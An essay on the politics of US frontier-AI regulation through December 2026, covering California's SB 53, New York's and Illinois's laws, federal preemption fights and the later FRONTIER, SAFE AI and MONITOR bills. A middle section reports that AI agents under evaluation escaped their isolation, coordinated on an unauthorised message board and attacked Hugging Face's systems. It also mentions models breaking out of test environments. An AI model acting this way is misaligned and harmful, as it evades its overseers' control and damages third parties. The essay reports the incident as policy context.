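State AI laws have probably brought a federal law nearer, but by early December 2026, more than two years after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Congress had enacted no binding safety rule for the developers of frontier models. The first serious federal bills took many of their definitions and duties from state laws, and the wish to override those laws helped bring some Republicans into negotiations. But the strictest federal bills came only after AI agents had attacked another company's systems and Democrats had won both chambers of Congress.

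### Two years without a federal law

In mid-September 2026, no AI safety bill seemed to have a critical mass of support, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). By 4 December, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI to consider but had passed none of them, Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

The executive branch did more than Congress. In June President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. By December a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. A later president could abandon both policies, as Trump did when he revoked Biden's order.

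This record fits Wiener's forecast that Congress would not act, but two years without a law is weak evidence for it. If Congress had a 10 percent chance of passing such a law each year, the probability of two years without one would be 81 percent. With a 30 percent chance each year, it would still be 49 percent, so even someone who was fairly hopeful about Congress in 2024 need not have been surprised.

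Leading Republicans objected to regulation itself, so "paralysis" is a poor description of their position. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that AI companies could "self-police". Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Without a floor vote, though, nobody can say whether most members agreed.

Federal work on AI was under way, as opponents of SB 1047 had said, but much of that effort in 2025 went into stopping states from regulating AI.

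### The attempts to stop state laws

On 22 May 2025 the House voted 215–214 for a large tax and spending bill that included a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws. The moratorium would have replaced those laws with "essentially nothing", in the words of LawAI, a legal research institute. Republicans used a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority. Senate rules require everything in such a bill to affect the budget, so Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, turned the moratorium into a condition on federal broadband money.

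Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, was worried about how the moratorium would affect her state's law protecting musicians from AI imitations. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version with more exceptions, but she withdrew her support a day later and proposed removing the moratorium. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July.

Fewer senators opposed the moratorium than voted to remove it. Cruz himself voted for removal once his deal with Blackburn had collapsed, and so did other Republicans who had been willing to accept the moratorium. But the opposition was still broad enough to defeat it. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had objected to the House version, and 17 Republican governors had asked Congress to drop the moratorium.

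House Republican leaders, with Trump's support, tried again in November to pass preemption by adding it to the annual defence bill. They gave up in early December after members of both parties objected. The two failures resemble that of the first Senate bill to override Vermont's food-labelling law, in that supporters of preemption offered too little in return each time.

Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order on 11 December 2025, he created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. He threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states with such laws and asked White House advisers to propose a federal law that would override conflicting state laws, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety. Wiener called the order "outrageous" and said Republican leaders just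 wanted to protect companies that were helping them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*.

The order did not stop states from regulating frontier models. New York's governor signed a frontier safety law eight days after the order, and Illinois enacted one the following July. The Justice Department's first intervention, in April 2026, was against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. States passed slightly fewer AI laws in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025, which might reflect the threat of lawsuits. But four legislatures, including Texas's, hold no regular session in even-numbered years, so some decline was likely anyway.

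### The laws in California, New York and Illinois

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise him on frontier AI. In July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener expanded a smaller bill, SB 53, to follow their advice to "trust, but verify", according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

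SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

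SB 53 requires much less than SB 1047 would have. It does not forbid companies from releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and Wiener dropped the requirement for outside audits. Broadband Breakfast reported that he predicted audits might return under California's next governor.

Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services may recognise a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards for reporting incidents are at least as strict as California's. A developer may then follow the federal standard instead. This applies only to incident reports, so a company would still have to publish its safety framework.

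Newsom went somewhat further in his signing message, writing that California was protecting its residents while pressing the federal government to act. He said that if the federal government adopted national standards that matched or exceeded SB 53's protections, the state would need to align its rules so that companies did not face duplicate or conflicting requirements. This conditional offer was much less than the critics of SB 1047 had asked for.

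New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to have safety frameworks and to report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she repeated Wiener's argument about federal inaction, saying the law built on California's framework while the federal government lagged behind.

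Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Critics of SB 1047 had warned of a patchwork of state laws, and by the summer of 2026 there was a small one. Its three laws are similar and differ mostly in how much they demand. A company could meet the strictest timetables by reporting every incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours when lives were in imminent danger, and hiring an auditor each year, although it would still have to deal with three state governments. The patchwork therefore resembles the state laws on data breaches, which companies learned to live with, more than the conflicting exhaust rules that carmakers feared. This suggests that the existing laws gave companies only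 a modest reason to want a federal replacement; their fear of what other states might add was probably a stronger reason.

### The June draft and the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk and could face penalties of up to $1 million a day. The maximum penalty for a 30-day violation would be $30 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation of SB 53.

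In return, the draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still have regulated how people used or deployed AI.

The draft drew heavily on SB 53. Both define a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of death or injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, and both use the same revenue threshold. They also require a company's framework to cover dangers from its internal use of a model, including the danger that the model will get around human oversight. The wording is so close that the drafters almost certainly worked from California's law or a text based on it.

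In an FAQ, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) said that the draft would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Illinois legislators had passed SB 315 only the month before, and the governor had not yet signed it, so the drafters were following the states closely. Trahan's office argued that these standards belonged at the federal level, although state attorneys general would still help enforce them. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override the three laws, but the sponsor's own FAQ is better evidence. Roll Call noted that the draft itself did not distinguish between federalising a state law and preempting it.

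The wish to override state laws also seems to have helped bring the sponsors together. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium, while Trahan wanted stronger oversight of AI companies. LawAI described the draft as a true compromise, in which Obernolte accepted significant new duties for developers. Without state laws to preempt, Trahan would have had less to offer him. Their bargain is what one would expect from Fu and Phillips-Robins's history of preemption. The moratorium's failure probably made it necessary, because it showed that Congress would not override state laws without something in return.

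The same bargain made the draft hard to pass. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the draft's preemption of state laws a "generational mistake". He said it would turn a floor into a federal ceiling, and that state legislators had been a backstop while Congress stalled. His group had already launched advertisements in Massachusetts against a ban on state AI laws. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that progressives in Trahan's own state pushed back too. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House, by contrast, had been sceptical of any strict requirements on companies.

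The sponsors responded by rewriting the bill. On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with three sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). One of them, Scott Peters, had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, so at least one of the members who had asked California to wait was now trying to pass a federal law on the same danger.

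The FRONTIER Act's requirements depended on the developer's size. They included model cards (public descriptions of a model's features and limits), risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The audit requirement went beyond SB 53 and resembled the one in the Illinois law.

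The new version preempted state rules only on the catastrophic risks that the federal rules would cover, leaving states free to legislate on child safety, privacy and consumer protection. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan said this met the central concern of Public Knowledge, a consumer group that then backed the bill. But the sponsors had also removed the three-year limit. ARI, Carson's group, objected that the bill would restrict the states permanently and that preemption would begin at once, while the private auditing market the bill relied on would take years to build. One supporter quoted by Capitol Releases also wanted state laws to stand until their federal replacements were ready.

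For example, if preemption began immediately but the federal audits took two years to arrange, Illinois could not fill the gap with its own audits in 2028. Companies would have a single national rule from the first day, but the public might temporarily have less protection than under the state laws.

### The Senate draft

Senators were working on a stricter proposal but had not published a text by mid-September. John Thune, by then the Republican majority leader, was negotiating with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report on the terms. Developers would have a duty to design their most advanced models to prevent catastrophes. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the developer could challenge the decision in court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

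A duty of care combined with a bar on dangerous releases is closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It would be remarkable for Republican leaders to accept both, given how many people had called SB 1047 extreme two years earlier. But the negotiators were still arguing over who should run the safety tests and how much power the government should have. Roll Call reported that Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak. Thune was unsure whether the bill would win support.

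State laws may have influenced this draft, but they did not prompt the senators' interest. Aides told Roll Call that the draft built on the bill Thune and Klobuchar had introduced before Wiener introduced SB 1047. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had published their licensing framework in 2023, were still pursuing their own bill. It would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control.

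### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack (METR, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

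Obernolte and Trahan published their draft the month before the break-in, so the break-in cannot explain it, but it helps explain what members said afterwards. When the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, the Republican cosponsor Erin Houchin said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment "just this week", according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. Houchin gave this as an example of the kind of incident that companies should have to disclose.

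By contrast, Congressman Jay Obernolte's office said the bill would create a uniform national standard "to prevent a patchwork of state regulations". The bill's sponsors therefore gave both explanations. The reasons politicians give in press releases may differ from their reasons for writing a bill, but Obernolte's account fits his earlier support for a moratorium.

From September onward, members of Congress talked more about the danger of AI than about differing state rules. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties with the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the break-in (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran promoted a bill that would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order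 a model's shutdown. Ro Khanna, who had opposed SB 1047, planned a bill that would ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards existed (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*).

Urgency did not lead to a quick vote. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican with his own kill-switch bill, said Congress could not pass an AI bill before the November elections, and probably not in the weeks between the elections and the new Congress either. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that he planned to ask the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single objection can stop.

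### The election and the November bills

Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and began preparing bills on independent testing, consumer safeguards and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Later that month, Axios reported on safety alarms inside the leading AI companies, and top Democrats demanded new restrictions (Mills, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*, 2026).

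On 19 November, sixteen days after the election, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, according to Targeted News Service. The same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, and by early December they had turned it into a draft. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, then introduced the MONITOR Act.

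Under all three proposals, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the evaluation of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. None would preempt stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

| Law or proposal | Main duties and powers | Effect on stricter state laws for frontier models |
|---|---|---|
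| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Not applicable |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Published frameworks, audits, whistleblower protection, fines of up to $1 million a day | Overrides rules on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Frameworks, audits and incident reports; developers decide on release | Overrides rules on catastrophic risk, with no end date |
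| Senate draft, September 2026 | Duty of care; government can block unsafe models | Overrides them |
| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Independent evaluation; government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Leaves them in place |
| SAFE AI Act | Government testing, binding safety standards, liability; government can block dangerous models | Leaves them in place |
| MONITOR Act | Independent evaluation and a licence before release | Leaves them in place |

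Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strictest of these. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the former AI Safety Institute, could limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities. It could also require human oversight of AI research, and so forbid companies from fully automating it. SB 1047 would have done little of this, and SB 53 does none of it.

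The sponsors mainly justified the SAFE AI Act by pointing to recent events. In Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs complained that companies wrote their own rules while their models broke out of test environments and hacked other companies. Beyer cited "recent AI incidents" and experts' warnings. The sponsors mentioned the states only to say that states could go further than the proposal. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

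These bills would add federal duties without removing any state ones, so they fit poorly with the theory that companies seek a federal law to escape differing state laws. A company might still gain a little if the federal requirements were so strict that few states chose to exceed them. But a company that mainly wanted uniform rules would have had much more reason to support the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

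State laws seem to have mattered most between the summer of 2025 and the summer of 2026, when they prompted the fight over preemption and shaped the terms of a compromise. The break-in and the election better explain why the later bills were so much stricter. The election probably also changed the prospects for preemption. Before it, Democrats who wanted a safety law had to offer House Republicans something in return for their help. Afterwards, they could expect to control the House floor.

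But dropping preemption may make a law harder to pass. Trahan said she was still talking to Obernolte, but he had not formally joined the revised bill, and Maloy was the only Republican backing any of the three. Democrats will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and Trump could veto any bill that passes. So although the new bills are much stronger than the summer's, they are not clearly closer to becoming law. One hopeful sign is that the president's practice has moved closer to regulation than his September posts suggested. Hashim and colleagues observe that Schiff's licensing system would in effect put the Trump administration's current approach into statute.

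Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act quickly, most of it would not take effect for another 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately. If it passed in April 2027, for example, most of the duties would begin in October 2028. The act would leave state laws in force, so the rules in California, New York and Illinois would still apply in the meantime.

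### Wiener's own demands of Congress

In January 2027 Wiener will join Congress, whose inaction he cited in arguing for SB 1047. His campaign page, *AI That Benefits Everyone*, repeated the complaint in stronger terms, saying that Congress had done "absolutely nothing" to govern AI. Further down, it acknowledged that Congress had passed "one narrow deepfake law", the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

Wiener's campaign also complicated his theory that the technology industry had incapacitated Congress. *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the campaign received more than $3 million from Public First Action, a group that favours AI regulation and gets substantial funding from Anthropic. Opponents criticised the money, and Wiener replied that the group supported him because he was the first legislator in the country to introduce and pass AI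 regulation. Whatever its motive, at least one leading developer was now funding efforts to regulate the industry, which makes it harder to treat the industry as a single force against legislation.

Wiener's platform would build federal law on SB 53. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and the full specifications that guide their models' behaviour, and report serious incidents to federal authorities. He wrote that "transparency is not enough" and also called for minimum safety standards, independent checks, steep fines and a federal regulator. Courts could halt a company's development if it repeatedly and wilfully broke the rules.

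After the election, Wiener asked for more. On 3 December he said that Congress should take "very strong action" within its first 100 days (Lotz, 2026, *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*). He wanted to block recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, until strong guardrails were in place, if it should be allowed at all. He also wanted to cap the computing power that companies use for research, development and training, so that more would go to consumer products and safety research. SB 1047 had no such cap and did not even require a licence.

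He also now thought there was less time to act. In August 2024 he had reassured Frazier that Congress could override California in "a year or two years or five years". Now he said there was no time to take "a year or two to figure it out", and pointed to a METR report that many people took as evidence that Anthropic had achieved recursive self-improvement. His new urgency addresses a gap in his original argument, which had never established that the danger would arrive before Congress could act. It also makes a state law a less adequate answer, since he was now asking for limits on AI development nationwide.

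Wiener said he was only "cautiously optimistic" about Congress, citing its poor record on technology, and that he had hoped it would act decisively before the end of 2026. He wants a seat on a select committee on AI if Democrats create one. But he will be a new member among 435, and Pho (2026), in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world’s congressional pick*, found it unclear how much influence he would have.

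He also opposes broad federal preemption of state AI laws, though in 2024 he had accepted that Congress could displace California's law with a reasonable one. The two positions are compatible if "broad" refers to proposals like the 2025 moratorium. He still supported federal AI standards in May 2026, when he told Mission Local (2026) that an ideal world would have them. A federal floor would provide such standards without displacing stricter state laws.

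His reasons for protecting state laws have changed, though. On his campaign page, he promised to defend the states' right to govern "when Washington won't". This is the inaction argument, which would no longer apply once Congress passed an adequate law. After the election he described the states as laboratories, which is a reason to keep state laws even if Congress acts. If Republicans offered to support a strong safety law in exchange for preempting state rules on catastrophic risk, he would have little reason to refuse under the inaction argument, but the laboratory argument might give him one.
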